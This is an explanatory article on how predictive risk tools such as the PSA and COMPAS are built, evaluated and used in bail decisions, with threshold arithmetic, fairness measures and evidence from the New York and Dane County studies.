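# Predictive algorithms in detention, lending, healthcare and tax audits: better average decisions and unequal harms

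## How does a prediction become a detention, a loan refusal or an audit?

Courts, lenders, health systems and tax agencies use statistical predictions to help decide whom to detain, lend to, treat or audit. A computer program, or sometimes a printed table of points, estimates how likely an outcome is in a new case based on records of thousands of past cases. Better estimates can mean fewer people in jail, fewer bad loans and earlier diagnoses. But every such system makes mistakes, and these can harm some groups more than others. Statisticians, lawyers and economists have therefore long argued about what fairness requires of these tools.

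The outcome to be predicted differs by domain. Before a trial, a court wants to know whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again while free. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will default. A health system looks for a medical need, such as undiagnosed diabetes, and a tax agency looks for returns that underreport the tax due. A model learns to predict a recorded outcome, called its target, which may differ from what the institution cares about, as an arrest differs from a crime.

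### From past records to a judge's decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) illustrates the steps well because its whole formula is public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it for American courts from about 750,000 past cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the tool. The developers chose three outcomes to predict: missing a court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. They then looked for the facts that best predicted each outcome and settled on nine, covering age, the current charge, criminal history and past court attendance. The formula does not use race, ethnicity or geography, according to the Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

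A hypothetical defendant has an earlier charge still pending, one past conviction, and one missed court date in the past two years. The point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) assign 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date. The total of 4 points out of a possible 7 converts to a risk score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, a calculation simple enough to do by hand.

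To turn a score of 4 into a probability, researchers have to follow up the people who received that score. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, did this for 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. Defendants with a score of 1 appeared in court 90.0% of the time, those with a 4 appeared 63.3% of the time, and those with a 6 appeared 48.5% of the time. On these figures, the invented defendant has about a 37% chance of missing court. The study left out people who stayed in custody throughout their cases, because they had no opportunity to miss a hearing. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which the outcome is visible only for some people, here those a judge chose to release.

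The next step is to set a threshold, the score above which the decision-maker acts. The PSA has no built-in threshold, so each jurisdiction writes its own table pairing scores with conditions of release, and the same score of 4 can bring different conditions in two neighbouring counties. The judge then decides, after hearing the lawyers and considering evidence that the score leaves out. That decision can differ from what the score alone would suggest. In Fulton County, Georgia, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research found that nearly 40% of detained people had one of the two lowest scores for missing court, while about 10% of released people had one of the two highest. Those detentions were not necessarily errors, because a judge may have been worried about violence rather than attendance, but they do mean that a tool's accuracy does not by itself determine its effect in a courtroom.

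COMPAS, the other tool that dominates this literature, is a commercial product. Northpointe, now called Equivant, first developed it in 1998, and agencies use it for decisions about prison, probation and parole as well as pretrial release. The company's manual, *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), describes the general method but doesn't give the weights. The general reoffending scale originally predicted any new misdemeanour or felony within two years. The violent reoffending scale combines five items: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking supervision rules, and problems with work and education. The software multiplies each item by a weight and adds the results. The pretrial scale is also a weighted sum, and Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) lists drug history, employment and time in the neighbourhood among its inputs.

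COMPAS then ranks the sum against a reference population and reports a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 usually counts as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 means that roughly 70% of the reference population had lower sums, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. The same person could score 6 against a different reference population. Age strongly affects the score. The manual describes a hypothetical 51-year-old with several past arrests for assault and weapons offences who scores 3 for violence. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8.

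Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on courts, conclude that most risk tools in criminal justice are older statistical models, not machine learning. The PSA's points appear to be rounded results of a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating yes-or-no outcomes. The only exception they could identify in use was at Pennsylvania's parole board, which used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. They attribute the prevalence of older models to the inputs, which are few and simple (age, record, pending charges, job) and leave little for a complicated method to discover.

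### Four possible results

However a court arrives at its score, a yes-or-no decision can turn out in four ways. In an example with invented numbers, a court scores 1,000 defendants and flags the riskier ones, but still releases everyone so that all the outcomes can be observed.

| | Miss court | Appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 (true positives) | 120 (false positives) | 240 |
| Not flagged | 80 (false negatives) | 680 (true negatives) | 760 |
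| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four quantities come straight out of the table:

- The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the outcome: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags anyway: 120 of 800, or 15%.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag: 80 of 200, or 40%.
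- The share of flagged people who do have the outcome is 120 of 240, or 50%.

A critic of this tool can say that half its warnings are wrong, while a defender can say that it wrongly flags only 15% of the people who would have turned up. Both figures refer to the same 120 defendants, but the first is a share of everyone flagged and the second is a share of everyone who would have turned up. The dispute over whether COMPAS is biased against Black defendants depends on a similar choice of total.

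All of these figures except the base rate change when the threshold changes. Two other measures describe the score itself. A score is calibrated across groups if, in each group, people with the same score have the outcome as often as the score indicates. Among defendants with an estimated risk of 30%, about 30 in 100 women and 30 in 100 men should miss court. Calibration is useful, but it is a weak guarantee. A program that gave all 1,000 defendants a risk of 20% would be perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole but would not help a judge distinguish between them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that very few validation studies report calibration measures.

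The AUC (short for "area under the curve") measures how well a score separates people who have an outcome from those who do not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the first group has a higher score than one from the second, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues found an AUC of 0.713 for missed court dates, 0.678 for new arrests and only 0.584 for the PSA's warning flag for violence. The first two are typical, since a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite put six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC can't detect bad calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every defendant's estimated risk would not change it.

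### Where to put the threshold

Suppose an official has a trustworthy probability p for each person. Acting on someone who would have had the outcome brings a benefit b. Acting on someone who would not have had it imposes a cost c. Both are relative to doing nothing. The expected gain from acting is then

p × b − (1 − p) × c

and this is above zero when p × b is larger than (1 − p) × c. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (b + c) > c, so the rule is to act when

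p > c / (b + c).

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) derive a more general version with a separate value for each of the four results in the table. It reduces to this one when doing nothing has a value of zero.

If the benefit of acting rightly is four times the harm of acting wrongly, then b = 4, c = 1 and the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. The invented defendant, at 37%, is well above it. If the benefit and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50% and the same defendant falls below it. On the New Mexico figures, lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% raises the share of defendants above it from about 7% (those with a score of 6) to about 45% (those with a score of 3 or more).

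So choosing the threshold is a value judgement, even though it looks like a technical setting. Evidence can show how often a week in jail makes someone lose a job, but it can't settle how many needless weeks in jail are worth one kept court date. The ratios people accept also vary widely by setting. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses the medical finding that patients typically benefit from diabetes screening once their risk passes 1.5%. Under the formula, that figure implies that the benefit of a rightly given test is about 66 times the burden of a needless one. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), on the allocation of donated kidneys, applies the same formula to whether a kidney should be kept in the normal order of offers or routed outside it. Its main results treat wrongly keeping a kidney in order as twice as bad as wrongly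 moving it out, which gives a threshold of two thirds.

The formula's result also depends on whose losses it counts. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) includes a model of lending in which a refused applicant counts as zero, because the lender never observes whether that person would have repaid. This fairly describes a lender's books but leaves out the loss to a creditworthy applicant who is refused. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the best threshold for a bank may not be the best one for society. They also point out that the formula assumes the same b and c for everybody, though detention may harm some people or communities far more than others.

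An agency that never discusses b and c still ends up with values for them. The most common way to judge a tool is by accuracy, the share of its decisions that turn out right. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that this treats both kinds of error as equally bad. In criminal sentencing, a wrongful imprisonment would count the same as a wrongful release. Accuracy can therefore be misleading. In the table above, the tool gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, but a court that flagged nobody would also get 800 right, so by accuracy the tool is no better than flagging nobody. With b = 4 and c = 1, though, the tool's flags are worth 120 × 4 − 120 × 1 = 360, while flagging nobody and flagging everybody are both worth zero.

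### Burdens, help and limited budgets

Detention, a loan refusal and an audit burden the people a tool flags, so a false positive harms someone for no reason. A diabetes test or a place in a care programme helps the people flagged, so the more harmful error is a false negative, which leaves someone without help they needed. Someone flagged by mistake may lose only an afternoon to an unneeded test.

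The same high estimated risk of missing court might lead a judge to detain someone, or a court to pay for the person's ride to the hearing, a policy that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues examine in a simulation. An unnecessary ride does much less harm than an unnecessary month in jail, so c is smaller and the threshold should be lower. When the court is offering rides, failing to help someone who needed one is the more serious error, because a missed court date typically prompts an arrest warrant and can lead to days or weeks in jail.

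When a budget limits the number of places, cases can no longer be decided separately, because giving one person a place denies it to someone else. The United States could feasibly screen every adult for diabetes, so the formula is enough to decide each patient's case on its own. But a tax agency has only so many auditors, and a hospital has only so many intensive-care beds. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) defines the working threshold under a hard limit as the score that fills the available places. If the court in the table could pay for only 100 rides, it would give them to the 100 riskiest defendants, and the others would go without even if their risk was far above 20%. Rides also cost more for defendants who live far from the courthouse, so a court that wants the most appearances for its money will favour people who live close by.

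This arithmetic doesn't show who is affected by the mistakes. Suppose the 1,000 defendants fall into two groups of 500, and the existing method makes 100 mistakes in each, for an accuracy of 80%. A new model makes 40 mistakes in the first group and 120 in the second, perhaps because it has fuller records on the first. Overall accuracy rises to 84%, so an agency could truthfully announce an improvement, even though accuracy for the second group has fallen to 76%. A model that helped both groups equally, or only the second, could have the same overall accuracy. Even if both groups have the same number of mistakes, most could be wrongful detentions in one group and wrongful releases in the other.

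## Do algorithms predict better than judges?

Counting mistakes was easy in the invented court because it released everyone and saw who came back. Real courts jail some defendants, and nobody finds out whether those people would have come back, so it is hard to tell whether an algorithm would do better than a judge. In the best-known study, a model built by researchers did much better than judges in simulation. The evidence on the simpler tools that courts actually use is weaker, and in one careful comparison the tool did worse than the judge.

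### Why the comparison is hard

Selective labels are a bigger problem here than when a researcher is only checking a score. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 50 who brought relatives who promise to get them to court, and jails the rest. Of the 50 released, 5 miss court. Of the 50 in jail, 20 would have missed it. A model that learns from the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for this kind of record and recommend releasing all 100, though the true figure for the whole group is 25%. Following its advice would release 50 jailed people it wrongly rates as low-risk and add 20 missed court dates. The model cannot correct for this because nobody recorded which defendants brought relatives.

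The other difficulty is omitted payoffs, which are aims of the judge that the researcher leaves out of the comparison. A judge who releases a single mother with a 40% risk of missing court may have estimated that risk accurately and decided that her children matter more. Other judges may care mostly about violent crime or racial inequity. If a study counts only missed court dates, these judges will seem to predict badly.

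Both problems tend to make the algorithm look better than it is, and some studies do not correct for them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation of Virginia's sentencing tool in which Stevenson and Doleac (2024) assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. Under that assumption, always following the tool would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. But the same assumption fails in the example of the relatives.

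### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tackled both problems using data on arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), a later reanalysis of the same records, reports about 1.46 million cases, of which 758,027 required a judge to decide on release. The setting helps with omitted payoffs because the law told these judges to consider only the defendant's risk if released. Unlike sentencing judges, they were not supposed to weigh punishment or deterrence.

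The algorithm used gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant has missed court before. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and combines them into a single prediction. This lets the model pick up combinations of facts that a short table of points would miss.

To deal with selective labels, the researchers used the fact that some judges are much more lenient than others and that chance largely decides which judge a defendant gets. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 700 of another 1,000. Because of the chance assignment, the two groups should be alike. From the lenient judge's 900, the algorithm selects the 200 with the highest predicted risk to jail. That leaves 700 people free, as many as under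 the strict judge, and their real outcomes are known because the lenient judge released them all. If 80 of these 700 missed court, against 105 of the strict judge's 700, then the algorithm chose its extra 200 detainees better than the strict judge did.

The method works only if cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Rambachan and Ludwig checked this in their version of the data by comparing cases from the same courtroom, shift, day of the week and month, and concluded that the assignment was close to random. The method can show what happens when an algorithm jails more people than a lenient judge, but not when it releases people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The records contain no information on what those defendants would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate it under several assumptions about how much the judges knew that the data did not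 record.

In simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7% when the algorithm jailed as many people as the judges did but chose them differently. Alternatively, the algorithm could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the study's main measure of "crime" was failure to appear, so these figures mostly reflect missed court dates.

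The gains came largely from the riskiest defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed extra people from across the range of risk, including many who were unlikely to cause any trouble, rather than starting with the riskiest and working down. Many of their mistakes involved the current charge. Judges tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

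Another result suggests that inconsistency was a large part of the problem. The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, with no information about who later missed court. This model, roughly an average of the judges, still did better than the real judges at reducing crime. It had no information about risk that the judges lacked, so its advantage presumably came from leaving out whatever made them treat similar cases differently.

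In the simulation, the algorithm could also achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from the release decisions rather than from differences in risk. Having smaller disparities than the judges is a modest standard, though, and an algorithm that meets it may still make errors that fall unequally on the two groups.

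All of these figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case and nobody can overrule it. No American court uses risk scores this way. The results show how much room there is for better prediction, but not how much of that improvement a court would get by giving the same predictions to judges.

### Which judges make mistakes, and where

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that judges' decisions, taken as a group, could be much better. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test for individual decision-makers that assumes much less about what they want. Under this test, a judge counts as making systematic prediction mistakes only if no combination of consistent preferences and private information could explain the judge's choices.

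If a judge regards a group of defendants as alike except for their risk, say white defendants aged 25 or under, and predicts that risk accurately, the judge will jail those above some threshold and release those below it. The people released should then never miss court more often than the people jailed would have. If, for example, released defendants in a high-risk band miss court 45% of the time, while jailed defendants in a low-risk band would have missed it at most 20% of the time, the judge's predictions cannot be accurate, whatever the threshold. The researcher works out the 20% ceiling from the records of more lenient judges.

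Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, each of whom had decided at least 5,000. At least 20% of them, or five judges, made systematic mistakes about the risk that defendants would miss court. The share ranged from 20% to 32%, depending on whether the researchers let race, age or the seriousness of the charge affect a judge's preferences. These figures include a strict correction for running many tests at once. Without that correction, about half the judges failed the test.

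The judges who failed the test treated low-risk and high-risk defendants as more similar than they were. Their largest errors all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and for most of these judges the largest error concerned Black defendants. Every judge passed the test for defendants in the middle of the risk range. For the median judge who failed, avoiding these mistakes would have been about as valuable as a 10-percentage-point cut in the share of released defendants who miss court.

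The test allows a judge to be more lenient towards, say, younger defendants, but it assumes that everything else about a case matters only as evidence of risk. Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example. If some unrecorded circumstance made defendants more likely to miss court and judges more reluctant to jail them, the judges would seem to be mispredicting risk when they were being merciful. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed the cases in which judges could set bail.

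Whether an algorithm would improve on the judges who failed if it took over all their cases depends on how much weight society gives to an unnecessary detention. For most of the weights that Rambachan and Ludwig tried, the statistical rule did better in the worst case, but over one range it did no better or did worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly summarise Rambachan's results as showing that replacing judges only where they make systematic mistakes is an improvement, while replacing every decision has ambiguous effects. A plausible reason is that judges learn useful things in the courtroom that are not in the data, and a rule that takes over every case loses that information.

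The New York evidence therefore supports the algorithm less strongly than the 24.7% and 41.9% figures suggest. It is strongest at the extremes, where some judges jail people who are very likely to return to court and release others who are very likely not to. Nobody has shown that these judges make mistakes about the many defendants in between.

### A tool in use against a judge

The PSA, the nine-factor points tool, is much simpler than the New York model. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the PSA's recommendations with a judge's decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The 1,891 cases came from a trial that randomly determined whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation, so the half in which the judge did not see it shows the judge's unaided decisions. The choice was between cash bail, which requires a deposit, and a "signature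 bond", which requires only a promise to return.

The judge, working alone, agreed with the PSA in about 70% of cases. When they disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher. It recommended cash bail in 195 cases where the judge accepted a signature, and a signature in only 89 cases where the judge set cash bail. Following the PSA would have meant cash bail for about 36% of these defendants, compared with 25% under the judge.

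The 195 cases are especially informative because the judge released the defendants on a signature bond and the records include what they did next. If a defendant stayed out of trouble, cash bail would have been unnecessary. The 89 cases are harder to assess because nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate only upper and lower limits for the difference between the PSA and the judge.

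Even so, the limits were narrow enough to show that the PSA alone produced more false positives than the judge, meaning cash bail for people who would not have missed court or committed a new offence. The difference was especially large for non-white defendants. There was no clear difference in false negatives, although harsher decisions should have caught more of the people who would miss court or offend. For new violent crime, the PSA's overall error rate was also higher than the judge's.

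A moderate view of how bad the two kinds of error are is enough to favour the judge. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge if an unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, it favoured the judge even if an unnecessary cash bail counted as only about a third as bad as a violent offence. Below those ratios, the data could not show which was better. The evidence did not favour the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

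These are interim results from one county, and they reflect more than the PSA's ability to rank people by risk. The researchers compared the judge's decisions with recommendations that depend on the county's own table as well as the scores. A county with a higher threshold would have had fewer false positives from the same scores. The finding is therefore evidence against letting this combination of scores and table decide cases in Dane County, and weaker evidence about the scores themselves.

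Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave a language model, Meta's Llama 3, the same facts about each defendant and asked it to make the bail decision. It too was harsher than the judge, and its decisions would have led to more unnecessary bail in every group. The prompt didn't specify what level of risk was too high, so the result may reflect a strict threshold as much as poor prediction. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

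### Can untrained people match the tools?

Some researchers study predictions made in experiments instead of court decisions. Participants, usually recruited online, read a short description of a defendant's age and criminal record and estimate whether the person will reoffend. They earn more money for better predictions. This avoids both problems with the court studies, because the researchers choose defendants whose outcomes they already know and the participants only have to judge risk.

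In the most famous of these experiments, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that such people did about as well as COMPAS. The comparison has damaged the reputation of commercial tools. *Psychological AI*, an article on building algorithms from ideas in human psychology, concludes that COMPAS predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the design of the experiment probably explains the result. Dressel and Farid told participants immediately after each prediction whether it was right. Lin and colleagues (2020) and Biswas and colleagues (2020) gave no immediate feedback, and their participants predicted considerably worse. Someone who sees the answer after every case can quickly learn the base rate and notice which facts matter. Judges learn about a missed court date much later, if at all, and never learn how a defendant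 they jailed would have behaved if released.

The experiments also give people a simpler task than judges have in court. Every description contains the same few relevant facts, while a real judge faces police reports, victims' statements, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner. Some of this extra information is useful, but judges may not use much of it. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, a simple rule with two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants.

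The experiments suggest that COMPAS gets most of its predictive power from a few obvious facts, which people can also learn to use if they get feedback on their predictions. The experiments do not show that a random person could replace a judge or a risk tool.

### From a research model to a courtroom checklist

The pretrial tools in use are only moderately accurate, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73, and sentencing tools vary more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine sentencing tools that found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so the extreme values came from smaller studies. An older review of 68 studies in 13 countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending.

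These figures don't show whether a tool predicts better than a judge. An AUC of 0.70 might be much better than one court's decisions and worse than another's. The shortage of calibration results also matters, because a court that jails people above a 20% predicted risk needs that prediction to match the actual risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also complain that validation studies rarely discuss how selective labels might distort their results.

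The New York simulation is therefore not evidence for whatever tool a court happens to have. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a flexible model on a very large set of local records and tested it against the judges who had decided those cases. The PSA is a simpler tool with weights from a national dataset. The difference in method may matter less than it seems, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods. But testing one tool against local judges doesn't show how another would compare, and most tools have never been tested this way.

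*CJA's Updated Release Assessment* (Fox and Peterson, 2020) describes the tool that New York City's courts introduced in November 2019 instead of the Kleinberg model. That tool replaced an assessment dating from 2003, which was already in use when the judges in the Kleinberg data made their decisions. The Kleinberg study therefore did not compare its model with judges working entirely without statistics.

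The current New York tool also makes very different recommendations from the PSA in Wisconsin. It recommended release without conditions such as bail in 88% of 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023, according to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*. The two places have different laws and defendants, so the figures do not show that one tool is better. But the PSA's main fault in Dane County was recommending bail too often, and a tool that recommends release in so many cases can hardly share it. Its errors are more likely to be recommending release for people who then miss court. Only a comparison with New York's judges could show whether it makes this error more often than they would.

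## What changes when judges are given the scores?

In the comparisons so far, either the judge decided or the tool did. In American courts, the judge decides after reading the score, so the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated depend on whether an accurate score changes the judge's decision. Often it won't, because the judge may already plan to do what the tool recommends, distrust the tool, follow it only for some defendants, or have information that the tool lacks. Even if the bail decision changes, the defendant may behave no differently.

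### The Dane County trial

The best evidence comes from the Wisconsin trial in which the judge alone made fewer unnecessary demands for cash bail than the PSA would have. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. A clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and court staff gave the judge a printout only if the number was even. The printout contained the PSA's scores, the defendant's record and a recommendation of either a signature bond or cash bail. Prosecutors could not steer cases into either group, because only the clerk knew which number was coming next.

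Staff calculated the scores in every case, so the researchers know what the printout would have recommended even when the judge never saw it. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the printout and 69.9% without it, according to the table in Ben-Michael and colleagues. The printout therefore added fewer than six matching decisions per 100 cases. It changed decisions in both directions, and the changes nearly cancelled out. The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each half of the trial, out of 943 cases without the printout and 948 with it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who had the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how much the PSA influenced them, because it includes decisions they would have made anyway.

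Whether the printout improved the judge's decisions can be tested by comparing errors in the two halves. Selective labels hide the total number of errors in each half, but random assignment makes it possible to measure the difference. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants, of whom some unknown number N would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. N should be about the same in both halves because defendants were assigned at random. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these people without the printout and 620 with it, the false positives are N − 600 and N − 620, so the printout prevented about 20 of them, whatever N is. False negatives, people who got a signature bond and then got into trouble, can be counted directly from the records.

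In the data that Imai and colleagues published, 211 of the 705 people released on a signature bond without the printout were arrested again, compared with 202 of the 705 released with it. The numbers were 218 and 221 for missed court dates, and 36 and 44 for violent offences. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a slightly updated version of the data, found no significant change in either kind of error, overall or by race or sex. But each half had fewer than 1,000 cases, so a real improvement of two percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

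Imai and colleagues found hints that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. The judge imposed cash bail on 41 of 196 women without the printout and 33 of 204 with it, a difference of eight people, so the evidence is weak. The researchers found little effect on racial differences.

All of these figures come from the first 12 months of a 30-month trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report, covers the whole trial and shows clearer changes in the decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Most of this difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less. Yet 28% of defendants in the printout group and 27% in the other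 group were arrested for a new crime, a difference easily explained by chance. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. In New Mexico, by contrast, attendance fell steeply as scores rose. The other explanation is that the type of bail rarely affected what defendants did. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would miss court or commit a crime on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The judge's choice made no difference to these outcomes for the other 95%, so even a perfect score could not have improved the outcomes much by changing the type of bail.

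If either guess is right, the trial is weaker evidence than it seems about whether judges can make good use of an accurate score. It tested a fairly weak score on a decision that may have had little effect.

### One commissioner

The trial also had very few decision-makers for its 1,891 cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), the trial's interim report, says that a court commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) says that only one judge took part. Either way, the cases provide a fair amount of evidence about how one man used the PSA but very little about how judges in general would. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the trial that the technology is far from transforming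 criminal justice. They may be right, but a trial in one county that relied mostly on one commissioner is weak evidence for that conclusion.

Hanson says he looked first at the score for missing court and the past absences behind it, then at whether the defendant had another case pending, and then at the score for new crime. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too crude, or to the overall recommendation, which he suspected reflected a hurried debate about community standards more than evidence. So when researchers measure how often he agreed with the recommendation, they are measuring his agreement with a part of the printout he relied on little.

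He still thought the PSA was the best tool he had and that it improved his decisions. He told a researcher he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail. His confidence is a reason to be wary of surveys that ask judges whether a tool helps them.

The court had 20 to 40 people to get through in an afternoon, and each hearing typically took three to seven minutes. Hanson also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and heard from both lawyers, sometimes about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. The lawyers usually got the printout only minutes before the session began, so they had little chance to argue from it or challenge it.

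### How a trial can change the judge

Trials of this kind assume that showing a judge the score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. Raji and Liu doubt this, because people like to be consistent. A judge who sees a score in only half of cases may ignore it altogether to treat everyone the same way.

One model assumes that a judge has some probability of deferring to the tool when the two disagree. In one version, that probability depends on the share of cases so far in which the judge has seen a score. The judge never defers below some threshold and always defers above it. If the threshold is 60%, a trial that shows scores in 50% of cases will find no effect, even though showing them in every case would change every decision on which the judge and the tool disagreed.

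The trial could also overstate the effect of full adoption. In a second version of the model, judges have a limited capacity to act on warnings and respond less as they see more people flagged as high-risk. In a third, they see the tool's mistakes and gradually lose trust in it. In both versions, a judge who sees every score would respond less than one who sees half of them.

Nobody has shown that any of these models describes Hanson, and the extreme version of the first can't describe him, because his decisions did shift when he had the printout. But he did mention a related problem. As he got used to the PSA, he thought he could partly guess what the printout would have shown in the cases without one. If he guessed well and acted on his guesses, the two halves of the trial became more alike and the measured effect shrank. One way to test for such effects is to vary the share of cases in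 which each judge sees scores, for example a quarter for one judge and three quarters for another, and compare the results. That requires many judges, which Dane County did not have.

### Bigger effects in weaker studies

Studies without random assignment tend to find larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 such studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio below 1 means the odds were lower with the tool. A ratio of 0.63 would lower a jailing rate of 40% to about 30%, and a ratio of 0.85 would lower a reoffending rate of 30% to about 27%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but cutting a court's jailing rate from 40% to 30% with no rise in crime would be a worthwhile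 improvement.

Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies they reviewed had a serious risk of bias, and they rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Many studies compare a court before and after it adopted a tool, but courts usually make other changes at the same time, which makes the tool's effect hard to isolate.

That comparison could be misleading in Dane County because, as Greiner and colleagues report, the county made other changes at about the same time. In July 2016 a new rule cut the average wait in jail for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48. In April 2017, the same month the PSA arrived, released defendants could start signing up for text reminders of their court dates. A researcher comparing the county before and after the PSA might well have credited it with less time in jail and better court attendance. Random assignment removes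 those other changes from the comparison, and the apparent benefit disappears.

The same doubt applies to some of the success stories. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* reports on a study of more than 60,000 people in North Carolina by the research organisation MDRC. Money bail became less common, with no increase in missed court dates or new crime. But the county had also trained its judges and magistrates in the standards for release and changed related policies, so the PSA may have contributed only a little to the improvement. Arnold Ventures also paid for the PSA's development. Results elsewhere vary widely. According to an opinion article in The Hill, pretrial detention fell dramatically in New Jersey after a reform that included risk assessment, but rose in Lucas County, Ohio.

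### Do judges simply defer?

Giving judges the scores had a large effect in Kentucky, but it didn't last. Critics of these tools often worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without weighing other evidence. If the judges had a strong automation bias, the effect would have lasted.

In 2011 Kentucky changed its law to require judges to consider a risk assessment in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the reform, as The Intercept (2020) reports, found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared because, Stevenson said, judges "were going back to their prior ways". The effect on detention was small even at first, according to the article in The Hill, presumably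 because many of the people who no longer had to post bail could have paid it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar decline in Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac found that a sentencing tool's influence weakened over time. Judges there never agreed on how to use it. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that the use of risk assessment varied widely from judge to judge, and a survey found that judges were quite divided in their attitudes to it.

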